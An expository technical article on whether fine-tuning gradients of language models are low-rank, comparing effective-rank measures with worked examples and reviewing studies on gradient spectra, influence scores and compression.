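# Low-rank structure of gradients in language model fine-tuning and its use for compression

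## What it means for gradients to be low-rank

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers first train the model on a broad corpus. They then often fine-tune it, which means they continue training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, to fit the model to a task. Training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. The usual loss on one example is the average of −log p over the tokens of the desired answer, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token.

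The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. The per-example gradient is the gradient for a single training example, written as one long vector. For a model with seven billion parameters, it has seven billion coordinates.

Several lines of research suggest that gradients vary mostly along a small number of directions, a property usually called "low-rank". If this is true, a short summary of each gradient can replace the full vector. However, papers apply the term to at least four different objects, and often treat evidence about one as evidence about the others.

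### Cosine similarity and singular values

The simplest way to compare two gradients is to take their inner product, which multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used cosine similarity to compare gradients from two fine-tuning datasets with identical answers but differently framed prompts. Gradients from the same dataset often pointed in similar directions, while gradients from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. The paper compared gradients for a single weight matrix, the final attention output projection, after subtracting the average gradient, and either choice can change the similarities.

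To compare thousands of examples, one can stack their gradients into a gradient matrix, with a row for each example and a column for each parameter. Singular value decomposition finds the direction in parameter space that accounts for as much of the rows' total squared length as possible, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for as much of the remainder as possible, and so on. The square of each direction's singular value is the squared length (the "energy") along that direction. The list of singular values is the spectrum, and the number of non-zero ones is the rank.

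Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, built such matrices for GPT-style models from 512 held-out text sequences, one row per sequence. They took the gradient of one weight matrix at a time and found different degrees of concentration for the query, value, attention-output and feed-forward matrices of the same layer. An effective rank therefore describes a particular set of weights and a particular set of examples at one point in training. The number of examples also limits the rank, regardless of what the model has learned. A matrix with 512 rows cannot have a rank above 512, even if it has 589,824 columns, one for each weight in a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs. An effective rank is evidence of low-rank structure only when it is well below the number of examples.

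### A spectrum worked by hand

Exact rank is of little use on real data because noise makes almost every singular value slightly positive. Researchers instead use effective rank, a count of the directions that carry most of the energy, which can be calculated with several formulas. For example, if a gradient matrix has squared singular values 90, 9 and 1, their shares p of the total energy are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

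| Measure | Formula | Value for 90, 9, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of non-zero singular values | 3 |
| Top share | largest p | 90% |
| Stable rank | 1 ÷ largest p | 1.11 |
| Participation ratio | 1 ÷ sum of p² | 1.22 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−sum of p ln p) | 1.43 |

The squared shares are 0.81, 0.0081 and 0.0001. They sum to 0.8182, so the participation ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8182, or about 1.22. For the entropy version, the terms −p ln p are 0.095, 0.217 and 0.046. They sum to 0.358, so its value is e^0.358, or about 1.43.

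All the counts equal k when k directions have equal shares of the energy, but they differ when the energy has a long tail. If one direction holds half the energy and a thousand others split the rest equally, the stable rank is 2, the participation ratio is 4 and the entropy effective rank is 63. Whether this matrix can fairly be called low-rank therefore depends on the formula. The entropy formula also has variants. Liu and colleagues apply it to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which correspond to squared singular values. Applying it to the unsquared singular values of the small example gives 2.17 instead of 1.43.

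Rescaling the rows also changes the spectrum. Three mutually perpendicular gradients with lengths 9.49, 3 and 1 have the spectrum 90, 9, 1, which is uneven only because their lengths differ. Rescaling each to length one raises every count in the table to 3. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) reports that examples with fewer answer tokens tend to have longer gradients, so without rescaling, a handful of examples with short answers can dominate a spectrum.

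### Four claims under one name

*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) conflates three kinds of results. It cites training runs that succeed inside a small subspace, spectra in which a few directions dominate, and weight updates of low rank. From these together it concludes that the gradient lies near a low-rank subspace, although each result concerns a different mathematical object.

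Low rank can describe the gradient of a single layer, kept in the shape of that layer's weight matrix. In a linear layer, each token contributes a rank-one matrix, the outer product of the layer's input at that token and the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The layer's gradient is the sum of these matrices, so an example with 50 tokens gives a gradient of rank at most 50, even in a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs. In a large batch, the token count is too high to be a useful limit, so whether the gradient is low-rank has to be measured. *AGZO* (2026) reports strongly concentrated spectra for such gradients in GPT-2 during fine-tuning on SST-2, a sentiment-classification task. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the stable rank of a layer's gradient falls during training with plain gradient descent, under restrictive assumptions about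 the form of the gradient.

A separate claim, about the gradient matrix, is that the gradients of many examples share a few directions. Each of these directions is a vector with one entry for every model parameter, whereas the singular vectors of one layer's gradient are only as long as the layer is wide. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two kinds of low-rank structure with unusual care and compress each differently. The earlier work they cite for shared directions is mostly indirect evidence from studies of curvature, from which they infer that the gradient matrix may also have low effective rank.

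Other papers apply the term "low-rank" to the total change in the weights between the start and end of fine-tuning. This is the idea behind low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix W and trains only an addition BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) hypothesizes that the change has low rank, and reports that rank one or two can suffice in GPT-3 layers of width 12,288. At rank two, B and A together contain about 49,000 numbers, compared with 151 million in W. This result shows that a good low-rank change exists, but not whether unrestricted fine-tuning would arrive at one.

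The final claim concerns the curvature matrix (the Hessian, or an approximation to it), which describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes in each direction. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) found that the gradient soon moves into the dominant subspace, which is the span of the few most sharply curved directions. Alignment with this subspace is usually measured as the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in it, and it depends on the training method. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) found the strongest alignment for the updates of plain stochastic gradient descent. Alignment stayed around 0.05 for the updates of Adam, the common optimiser for language models, which rescales each coordinate by its own history.

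### Why none of them implies another

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show that the first three meanings differ. Suppose four examples each have a layer gradient with a single non-zero entry, which has the same value but a different position for each example. Each layer gradient has rank one, but the four are mutually perpendicular, so the gradient matrix has the full rank of four. Training equally on all four examples changes every weight by the same amount, so the total weight change has rank one. Training equally on only the top-left and bottom-right examples changes the weights by a multiple of the identity matrix, which has rank two even though each step has rank one.

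The reverse can also happen. If every example's gradient for a layer is the identity matrix, the per-example gradients all share one direction, but the layer gradient and the total change both have full rank. Two full-rank steps can add up to a rank-one change, for example when both are diagonal matrices, one with entries 1 and 1 and the other with entries 1 and −1. In *GaLore*, Zhao and colleagues project each layer's gradient into a small subspace, which makes each step low-rank, and recompute that subspace periodically, for instance every 200 steps, so that the accumulated change can reach full rank.

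The claim about curvature needs a different example because it concerns the average gradient, not the spread of individual gradients. Suppose two examples have gradients (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and the curvature matrix is approximated, as is common, by the sum of each gradient's outer product with itself. The first coordinate holds 99% of the energy and is by far the most curved direction, but the average gradient is (0, 1), which has no component in that direction. Now suppose there are a thousand examples, and each gradient has a component of length 1 in a common direction and a component of length 10 in a private direction of its own. The average gradient lies exactly along the most curved direction, but that direction holds only 1.1% of the energy, and the participation ratio of the gradient matrix is about 911.

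The rank of a layer's gradient doesn't determine how curved the loss is along it. A rank-one gradient can point in a direction where the loss has little curvature, and so can a low-rank weight change. Even when gradients align with high-curvature directions, the total weight change may not, because steps along those directions can overshoot and cancel while slower movement in other directions accumulates. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) discusses the related finding that updates confined to the dominant subspace, which contains the directions of highest curvature, often fail to lower the loss.

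The properties may still occur together in real networks, but only measurement can show whether they do. In a 120-million-parameter LLaMA model, *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) found that the leading input-side directions of a layer's gradient cover the most curved directions well, while the leading output-side directions cover them less well.

### Why anyone compresses gradients

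Nikdan and colleagues select fine-tuning data for Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, from a pool of 200,000 examples. At two bytes a number, one gradient takes 14 gigabytes. The full gradient matrix takes

200,000 × 7,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2.8 petabytes.

With 8,192 numbers per example in place of seven billion, the total is

200,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 3.3 gigabytes,

which fits in the memory of a laptop. The usual way to get from one to the other is random projection, multiplication by a random matrix that shortens each vector while roughly keeping lengths and inner products. A cruder economy is to ignore most of the model: *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) computes gradients for the last layer only, and then projects those as well.

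Projection saves storage, but each gradient must still be computed first. According to Nikdan and colleagues, doing this for the whole pool takes about as much compute as one full training pass over it. They therefore compute gradients in full for only a few thousand landmark samples and use those to estimate the rest.

### Influence scores

Stored gradients are mostly used to estimate how training on one example would change the loss on another. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a training example and h the gradient of the loss on a test example. A small gradient descent step on the training example, with step size η, moves the parameters by −ηg, which changes the test example's loss by −η(g · h) to first order. The inner product g · h is the simplest influence score. If it is positive, the step lowers the test example's loss. Scaling both gradients to length one turns the score into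 cosine similarity.

A single step is a poor model of a whole training run. The classical influence function asks a different question: if one gave a training example slightly more weight and trained to convergence again, how would the result on the test example change? The answer puts an inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients:

g · (C + λI)⁻¹ h

Here C is the curvature matrix, I the identity matrix and λ a small positive constant that keeps the inversion stable. A modern network's full Hessian is too large to invert. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists common substitutes, which are the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher matrix. The empirical Fisher matrix is the average of each gradient's outer product with itself.

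The inverse shrinks steep directions and magnifies flat ones, so a summary that keeps 99% of each gradient's energy may preserve the inner product but badly distort the curvature-weighted score. Suppose the curvature is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with g = (10, 1), h = (10, −1) and λ = 0. The inner product is 100 − 1 = 99, and the curvature-weighted score is 100/100 − 1/1 = 0. Dropping the second coordinate, which holds about 1% of each gradient's energy, changes the inner product only from 99 to 100. But it changes the weighted score from 0 to 1, so an example with no predicted effect now appears to have one. A larger λ reduces this problem because it brings the weighted score closer to a rescaled inner product.

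### The linear datamodeling score

Testing whether influence scores predict anything requires retraining. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*. Researchers draw many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record each model's output on a chosen test example, typically its loss. They predict the output for each subset by summing the influence scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman (rank) correlation between predictions and outputs, averaged over test examples. A value of 1 means the method ranks all the retrained models correctly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

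According to Park and colleagues, the test requires 100 to 500 trained models, which confines it to small systems. Randomness in training complicates it further, because two runs on the same subset give different outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) derive the effect on the ordinary (Pearson) correlation in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. With outputs averaged over R runs per subset, the measured correlation is the true value divided by √(1 + s/R), where s is the variance due to training noise relative to the variance due to the data. They estimate s at 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. With five runs per subset, a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as 0.39 in the image setting and 0.48 in the language setting. Scores from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable unless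 they have been corrected for this noise.

The definition also assumes that a subset's effect is the sum of its examples' scores. Suppose that four training examples form two pairs of duplicates, and that a model answers a test question correctly only if it has seen one of each pair. By symmetry all four examples deserve the same score, so every subset of two gets the same prediction, but only four of the six subsets produce a correct answer. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case with the same four-to-two split, in which directly predicting each subset's outcome gives a rank correlation of 1. The paper also notes that rank correlation ignores magnitude, so a method can order the retrained models perfectly and still be far wrong about how much the data changed them.

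## Measurements of gradient spectra

The most direct way to test whether gradients share a few directions is to examine the spectrum of their gradient matrix. For language model fine-tuning, the ideal matrix would have one row for each training example, all computed at the same weights. Four studies use similar matrices, but none uses this one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, use one row for each training step. Liu and colleagues use one row per text, but during pretraining. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, fine-tune speech recognisers and use one row per dialect. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, also uses one row per text, but takes derivatives with respect to a hidden state (the vector that one layer passes to the next) rather than the weights.

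| Study | Model and training | One row | Rows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | DistilRoBERTa, private fine-tuning on SST-2; query and value matrices | average gradient of one step | 2,000 | k-th singular value falls roughly as k^−0.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-style models, pretraining on web text; last attention output matrix | one text sequence | 512 | concentration varies with the architecture |
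| Wang and colleagues | three speech models, fine-tuning on Chinese dialects | average gradient for one dialect | 5 | participation ratio near 5 in successful runs |
| Bell | Mistral-7B and two 14-billion-parameter models, no further training; middle hidden state | one text prefix | 200 | 128 directions hold about 99% of the energy |

The first three papers test versions of the claim about the gradient matrix, while Bell's results provide only indirect evidence about it. None of the four measures the curvature of the loss or the total change in the weights.

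### Gradients from private fine-tuning

Li and colleagues wanted to explain why differentially private fine-tuning works as well as it does, not to compress gradients. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any single training record. The standard method clips each per-example gradient to a maximum length, averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every coordinate. The total noise grows with the number of parameters, while the gradient does not, so theory suggested that large models would learn badly. Yet on SST-2, the small language model DistilRoBERTa reached about 90% accuracy with privacy and 92% without it.

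Their explanation is that the noise does little harm if the gradients occupy few directions. Let G₀ be the greatest length of any gradient, and let G_k be the greatest length that remains after removing each gradient's component in a well-chosen k-dimensional subspace. Li and colleagues prove that if G_k ≤ G₀k^−c for some c above 1/2, the bound on the excess training loss no longer depends on the number of parameters. The proof covers only convex losses, for which every local minimum is a global minimum. The losses of language models are not convex, so Li and colleagues turned to measurement.

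One study fine-tuned the query and value matrices of DistilRoBERTa's attention layers, about seven million weights, for 2,000 steps and saved the average clipped gradient at each step before adding noise. The first 1,000 singular values of the matrix of saved gradients fell roughly as k^−0.6. The study concludes that a few principal components control the gradients, but it does not state what share of the energy they hold. If the same power law held for all 2,000 singular values, the first direction would hold 22% of the energy, the first 10 would hold 55% and the first 100 would hold 80%.

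This decay is slower than the theorem needs. With 20% of the energy outside the first 100 directions, removing those directions leaves a typical gradient with √0.20, or about 45%, of its length. The theorem's condition allows less than 10% at k = 100, because 100^−1/2 is 0.1. A spectrum like this could meet the condition only if the longest gradient were more than four times as long as a typical one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not fully validate the condition.

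The decay appeared in every setting tested. It changed only moderately when the analysis used 4,000 gradients or left out the first 300 steps, where gradients tend to be longer. It appeared in RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, with 14 million and 50 million trainable weights, and in DistilGPT-2, which was fine-tuned to generate text rather than classify it.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa again, keeping only the part of each average gradient that lay along the leading directions from the earlier run. With 100 directions, the model regained its original accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the spectrum, because directions from one run remained useful in another. However, the result depended on having the model classify a sentence by filling in a word in a template. When they attached a randomly initialised classification layer instead, some runs reached about 90% accuracy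 and others stayed near chance (50%). SST-2 also has only two labels, which makes overlapping gradients more likely.

### Averaging before measuring

Each row of this matrix is an average over a batch of examples, and averaging makes gradients look more alike. In the earlier example, each of a thousand gradients has a component of length 1 in a common direction and one of length 10 in a direction of its own. When they are averaged, the common component still has length 1, but the other components combine to a length of 10 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.32. Averaging raises the common direction's share of the energy from about 1% to 91%.

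Averaged gradients are the right thing to measure in a study of training, because the optimiser uses them. They are much less useful for judging whether 100 numbers could replace the gradient of a single example. The rows of the matrix also come from different steps in training, and accuracy had levelled off by step 200, so nine-tenths of the rows come from a model that had largely finished learning the task.

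The rows in Liu and colleagues' matrices are closer to single examples, but they can still average over many documents. For most of their 12-layer models, each row comes from the mean loss over one sequence of 65,536 tokens. A fine-tuning example may have only a few dozen answer tokens, so its gradient could be far more idiosyncratic.

Liu and colleagues mainly compare models that have reached the same validation loss, and they find that the gradients of such models can differ in how concentrated they are. For example, the gradient spectrum changed markedly when they replaced full attention with a sliding window over nearby text. Three runs of one configuration with different random seeds gave almost identical spectra, which rules out chance variation in training as the cause. However, all three runs used the same held-out texts, so the results could still depend on which texts were chosen.

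### How many gradients are enough

A small sample can hide low-rank structure as well as create the appearance of it. Suppose n gradients of equal length point in random directions within a k-dimensional subspace. Two random directions in k dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/k, and from this it follows that the participation ratio is about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)/k).

If k is 100, 2,000 gradients give a participation ratio of 95, close to the true value of 100. With 200 gradients the ratio is 67, and with five it is 4.8. Five gradients scattered over a million dimensions would give 5.0, so a sample of five is barely enough to distinguish 100 dimensions from a million.

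Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three speech recognisers built on language models to transcribe five Chinese dialects. At each of 391 steps, they computed one gradient per dialect from 128 recordings. In runs that converged, the participation ratio of the five gradients rose quickly and stayed near its maximum of 5. In runs that failed, mostly at the highest learning rate, it stayed low or kept fluctuating. A value near 5 means that the five gradients were almost perpendicular and similar in length, but the gradients of individual recordings could still share a subspace of 100 dimensions or fewer. The ratio is more useful as a warning sign of unstable training, although strong concentration accompanied failure here, contrary to the usual association.

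Bell's measurements have the opposite error. With 200 text prefixes per model, the leading 128 directions held about 99% of the energy in Mistral-7B, Qwen3-14B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. With only 200 rows, even a perfectly flat spectrum would put 128/200, or 64%, of the energy in the first 128 directions. The measured figure is well above this baseline and looks like strong concentration.

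Bell then tested whether the directions were stable, using two separate sets of 200 prefixes for each model. Within each set, 128 directions held about 99% of the energy, but the directions from the first set held only 5–7% of the energy in the second. For Mistral-7B, they held 6.7%, while 128 random directions would hold 3.1% on average, since the model's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. A compression scheme built on the first set's directions would therefore have kept little of the energy in a new gradient.

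Unequal gradient lengths could produce both the high concentration and the poor transfer without any shared structure. If 200 gradients are mutually perpendicular, and 128 have length 10 and the other 72 have length 1, then 128 directions hold 99.4% of the energy. Each of those directions belongs to a single example, so none of them helps represent gradients from the next sample. Bell does not test this explanation.

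Sample size also complicates Bell's comparison between models. For GPT-2 models, TinyLlama and Phi-2, Bell used 2,000 prefixes, and the leading 128 directions held only 53–58% of the energy. Bell associates strong concentration with newer architectures and longer training, but the three most concentrated models were measured with a tenth as many samples, so the results cannot separate the effect of sample size from that of architecture and training.

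Bell's result does not carry over directly to weight gradients. A derivative with respect to a hidden state has a few thousand coordinates and is only one of the two factors in a layer's weight gradient. The other is the layer's input. But the split-sample test works for any gradients, and it shows whether directions found in some examples capture the gradients of others, which is what matters for compression.

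### A shared mean direction

A component shared by all gradients can dominate the spectrum. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and a vector of length 1 unique to that gradient, with all of these vectors mutually perpendicular. One direction then holds about 90% of the energy. Centring the gradients, which means subtracting their average from each one, removes the common vector and leaves a flat spectrum.

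Whether to centre depends on the use. For a test gradient h, the simplest influence score of training example i is

(m + eᵢ) · h = m · h + eᵢ · h,

where eᵢ is that example's private vector. The term m · h is the same for every training example. It affects the size of the scores but not their order, so a summary that keeps only the common direction retains 90% of the energy and loses the entire ranking. The same holds for curvature-weighted scores, which are also linear in the training gradient. For selecting data, the centred spectrum is therefore the more informative one. For reconstructing the gradients themselves, the uncentred spectrum is the right one.

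None of the formulas in the four gradient studies subtracts the mean. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a consistent gradient direction throughout training would therefore count as a leading component. A large common mean is an unlikely explanation for Bell's result, because it would have appeared in both sets of prefixes and carried over from one to the other.

### The choice of statistic

The formulas for effective rank disagree widely on a spectrum like the one Li and colleagues found. Their power law, again extended to all 2,000 singular values, gives these results:

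| Statistic | Value for singular values k^−0.6, k = 1 to 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Stable rank | 4.5 |
| Participation ratio | 15 |
| Entropy effective rank, from squared singular values | 88 |
| Entropy effective rank, from unsquared singular values | about 1,300 |

One could argue from the first figure that the gradients are nearly one-dimensional, and from the last that they fill most of the available space. Squaring the singular values reduces the weight of the long tail, and the stable rank divides the sum of those squares by the largest one.

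*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) reports a disagreement of this size in real data, although in hidden states rather than gradients. In a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, one direction held 99.5% of the variance. The entropy effective rank was 1.06 when computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which correspond to squared singular values, and 120 when computed with RankMe, which applies the same entropy formula to unsquared singular values. If the other 1,023 directions shared the remaining variance equally, the dominant direction would account for only 31% of the sum of the unsquared values, which explains why it has little effect on RankMe. Rescaling every hidden state to the same length raised the eigenvalue-based rank from 1.06 to 309.

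Centring can even reverse a trend. Wang fine-tuned the model on databricks-dolly-15k, a set of instructions and answers, at 15 times the normal learning rate. RankMe fell in all three training runs when Wang centred the hidden states, but rose in two of the three without centring. These trends need not occur in gradients. But the formulas are the same, so a study that tracks gradient rank over time could reach opposite conclusions depending on centring, a step that papers often leave out.

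### Spectra of a single layer's gradient

The gradient of one layer, kept in the shape of its weight matrix, has rank at most the number of tokens in the batch, not the number of examples. For a task with one-word answers, the limit is much lower in the feed-forward matrices of the last block, because only the positions that predict an answer affect the loss there. A batch of 16 sentences therefore gives a rank of at most 16 in those matrices.

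SST-2 is a task of this kind, so it is poorly suited to testing whether low rank is a property of the model. The concentrated GPT-2 spectra in *AGZO* come from SST-2 and should be compared with the number of tokens that contributed to each gradient, which limits its rank. Decay well below this limit, or decay that persisted with large batches of long texts, would be better evidence of such a property.

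*Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Random Subspaces* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on the premise that fine-tuning gradients rapidly converge to a small subspace, for which it cites earlier work. The method estimates gradients by changing the weights slightly and measuring the effect on the loss. To reduce the error in these estimates, it changes each weight matrix only within a small subspace. With the language model OPT-1.3B on SST-2, random subspaces scored 93.4, compared with 91.5 for subspaces taken from the weights and 89.6 for subspaces taken from estimated gradients.

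Choosing the subspace from estimated gradients did not work better than the alternative. This suggests that success may not depend on finding the directions that the true gradients occupy, but the estimates are noisy and may have picked out the wrong subspace. The result shows that low-rank updates can train the model, but it provides little evidence about how concentrated the model's gradients are.

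### Fine-tuning compared with pretraining

*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* states that fine-tuning gradients stay near a low-dimensional subspace that changes slowly, while pretraining gradients occupy a high-dimensional subspace that shifts substantially. If so, compression methods that work in fine-tuning may fail in pretraining.

The paper assumes this difference without measuring it. Its method uses occasional accurate gradients to clean up a stream of noisy ones, and its convergence proof predicts no benefit in pretraining because the low-rank assumption fails there. The authors call this prediction consistent with their decision to experiment only on models pretrained by others, but those experiments cannot confirm a prediction about pretraining from scratch.

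The works the paper cites for low-rank structure in fine-tuning do not support the contrast either. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer trained image classifiers from scratch, and Li and colleagues describe their result as a small gradient subspace that remains stable for long periods of training. *GaLore*, also cited, includes experiments on pretraining language models. If anything, these sources suggest that some concentration occurs in both stages.

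One of the paper's experiments gives indirect evidence about how fast the useful directions change during fine-tuning. The authors fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with heavy compression and varied how often the accurate gradients arrived. With an accurate gradient every 20 steps, the model solved 20.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. With one every 50 steps it solved 9.0%, not much better than the 7.2% it solved with none. The directions therefore stayed useful for a few dozen steps. They changed slowly enough for this method to work, but the subspace was far from fixed. Part of the decline may come from the compression, since noisy updates can move the weights in the wrong direction.

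The published spectra are not enough to compare fine-tuning with pretraining. Li and colleagues measured batch-averaged gradients while fine-tuning small models from 2019, whereas Liu and colleagues measured gradients from long texts during pretraining, in a different weight matrix. Any difference between their results could come from the models, the weight matrices, or the use of batch averages in one study and long texts in the other. A fair test would compute per-example gradients in one model before and after pretraining, using the same texts and weight matrices, and check the leading directions on texts not used to find them.

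The fine-tuning evidence is also narrow, because none of the weight-gradient spectra comes from reinforcement learning or from instruction tuning of a current chat model. Wang's study involves instruction tuning, but it records hidden states, whose rank can change while the rank of the gradients stays the same.

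## Why gradients of different examples overlap

Spectra show how concentrated a set of gradients is, but they don't explain why or show whether other data would give the same result. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, partly explains the concentration because it gives every gradient in a linear layer the same simple form.

### One token, two vectors

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers. For each token, a linear layer multiplies its weight matrix W by an input vector a, called the activation, to produce the output z = Wa. Backpropagation then computes the error e, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of z.

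These two vectors determine the gradient. Raising the weight in row i and column j by a small amount δ raises the i-th output by δaⱼ, which changes the loss by eᵢaⱼδ. The derivative for that weight is therefore eᵢaⱼ, and the derivatives for all the weights form the outer product eaᵀ. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of a, so its rank is one. Since the same weights process every token, the gradient for a text of T tokens is a sum,

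G = e₁a₁ᵀ + e₂a₂ᵀ + … + e_T a_Tᵀ,

which is why the number of tokens limits its rank. The identity is exact for any data and any weights. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, checked it on the small matrices that LoRA trains. Gradients assembled from activations and errors had a cosine similarity of 1.000000 with gradients computed one example at a time.

For two examples of one token each, the inner product of the gradients is

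Σᵢ Σⱼ (eᵢaⱼ)(e′ᵢa′ⱼ) = (e · e′)(a · a′).

The length of each gradient is also the length of its error times the length of its activation, so the cosine between two gradients is the cosine between their errors times the cosine between their activations. If the activations have a cosine of 0.8 and the errors a cosine of 0.1, the gradients have a cosine of 0.08. Two texts on the same subject may produce very similar activations, but if the model makes different mistakes on them, their gradients will be almost perpendicular.

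### From pairs to many examples

For n single-token examples, the n-by-n table of inner products between gradients is the entry-by-entry product of the corresponding tables for activations and errors. If the activations lie in a 10-dimensional subspace and the errors in a 20-dimensional one, every gradient is a linear combination of the 10 × 20 = 200 outer products of their basis vectors. The gradient matrix therefore has rank at most 200, however many examples there are.

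The rank of the gradients also has a lower limit. Gradients built from linearly independent activations are also linearly independent, as long as no error is zero. Likewise, linearly independent errors give linearly independent gradients, as long as no activation is zero. If the activations in this example have rank 10 and the errors rank 20, the gradients have a rank between 20 and 200. The gradients can therefore have low rank only if both the activations and the errors do.

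These limits concern exact rank. Hu and colleagues note that for such high-dimensional gradients, exact rank is typically close to the number of examples. A similar rule holds for effective rank if activations and errors vary independently. Each share of the gradients' energy is then an activation share times an error share. As a result, the gradients' stable rank, participation ratio and entropy effective rank (computed from squared singular values) are each the product of the corresponding values for activations and errors. For example, activations with a participation ratio of 3 and errors with a participation ratio of 50 would give gradients with a participation ratio of 150.

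K-FAC, a common approximation to the curvature matrix, treats activations and errors as separable in the same way. This can only be approximately true, because the error depends on what the model predicted from those activations.

### Adding up the tokens of a sequence

For longer texts, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, write the inner product as a sum over every pair of tokens, one from each example:

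G · G′ = Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ · a′ₛ)(eₜ · e′ₛ).

The upper limit of 200 still holds if the two subspaces contain the activations and errors of every token. The cosine rule and the lower limit no longer hold, because the contributions of different tokens can reinforce or cancel each other.

Suppose two examples have 50 tokens each, all activations and errors have length 1, and every pair of different tokens contributes 0.08 to an inner product, whether or not they come from the same example. The inner product of the two examples' gradients is then 2,500 × 0.08 = 200. Each gradient has a squared length of 50 + 2,450 × 0.08 = 246, so the cosine is 200/246, or 0.81. Summing over tokens raises the similarity from 0.08 to 0.81, and averaging over a batch raises it in the same way.

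The cosine is lower if token gradients resemble others in their own example more than those in the other example. If pairs within an example contribute 0.3 each, the squared length is 785 and the cosine falls to 0.25. If the contributions have mixed signs, the cosine can fall to zero. Long answers may have more similar gradients than short ones, but this does not follow from the algebra alone.

### Why activations might concentrate

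Activations often share a large common component. For example, many networks apply the ReLU function between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average output is positive. If its inputs are independent standard normal numbers, its outputs have a mean of 0.40 and a mean square of 0.50. The direction of the mean then holds 0.40²/0.50, or 32%, of the energy, so the activations have a stable rank of about 3 in any wide layer. Even two unrelated inputs produce activations with a cosine similarity of about 0.32.

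Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, prove limits of this kind for networks with random initial weights. For transformer blocks, the limit depends on depth and on how often each token occurs, but not on layer width or text length. Their evidence for trained networks is empirical. The stable rank of the feed-forward activations stayed far below its maximum of 3,072 while they trained a small GPT-style model.

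The same study's results for gated activations, which multiply two signals together, are a reason for caution. Many current models, including the Llama family, use these activations. In an experiment with random weights, they had almost no common component, and their stable rank grew with the layer's width.

The other reason is that the weight-matrix gradients in the GPT-style model did not look low-rank, even though the activations did. Davis and Drusvyatskiy measured the gradients' nuclear rank, which is the squared sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares, and found that it stayed large in most layers. A few directions could still dominate, because nuclear rank gives a lot of weight to a long tail of small singular values. For example, the k^−0.6 spectrum from private fine-tuning, extended to 2,000 singular values, has a stable rank of 4.5 but a nuclear rank of about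 560. The large nuclear rank is consistent with the product rule, because when examples share an activation m, example i contributes eᵢmᵀ to the gradient, and these contributions still vary as much as the errors eᵢ do.

Shared formats may also make gradients overlap. Instruction datasets often put the same markers around every question and answer, so activations near those markers may be similar. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) uses an even more uniform format for SST-2, following each sentence with "It was" and a blank, which the model fills with "great" or "terrible". The paper does not measure how this template affects the similarity of gradients, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

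### Errors and the number of labels

Backpropagation starts at the model's output, where the model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the error at the logits is p − y, where p is the list of probabilities and y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The entries of p − y sum to zero, so with C possible answers, the errors from all examples span at most C − 1 dimensions.

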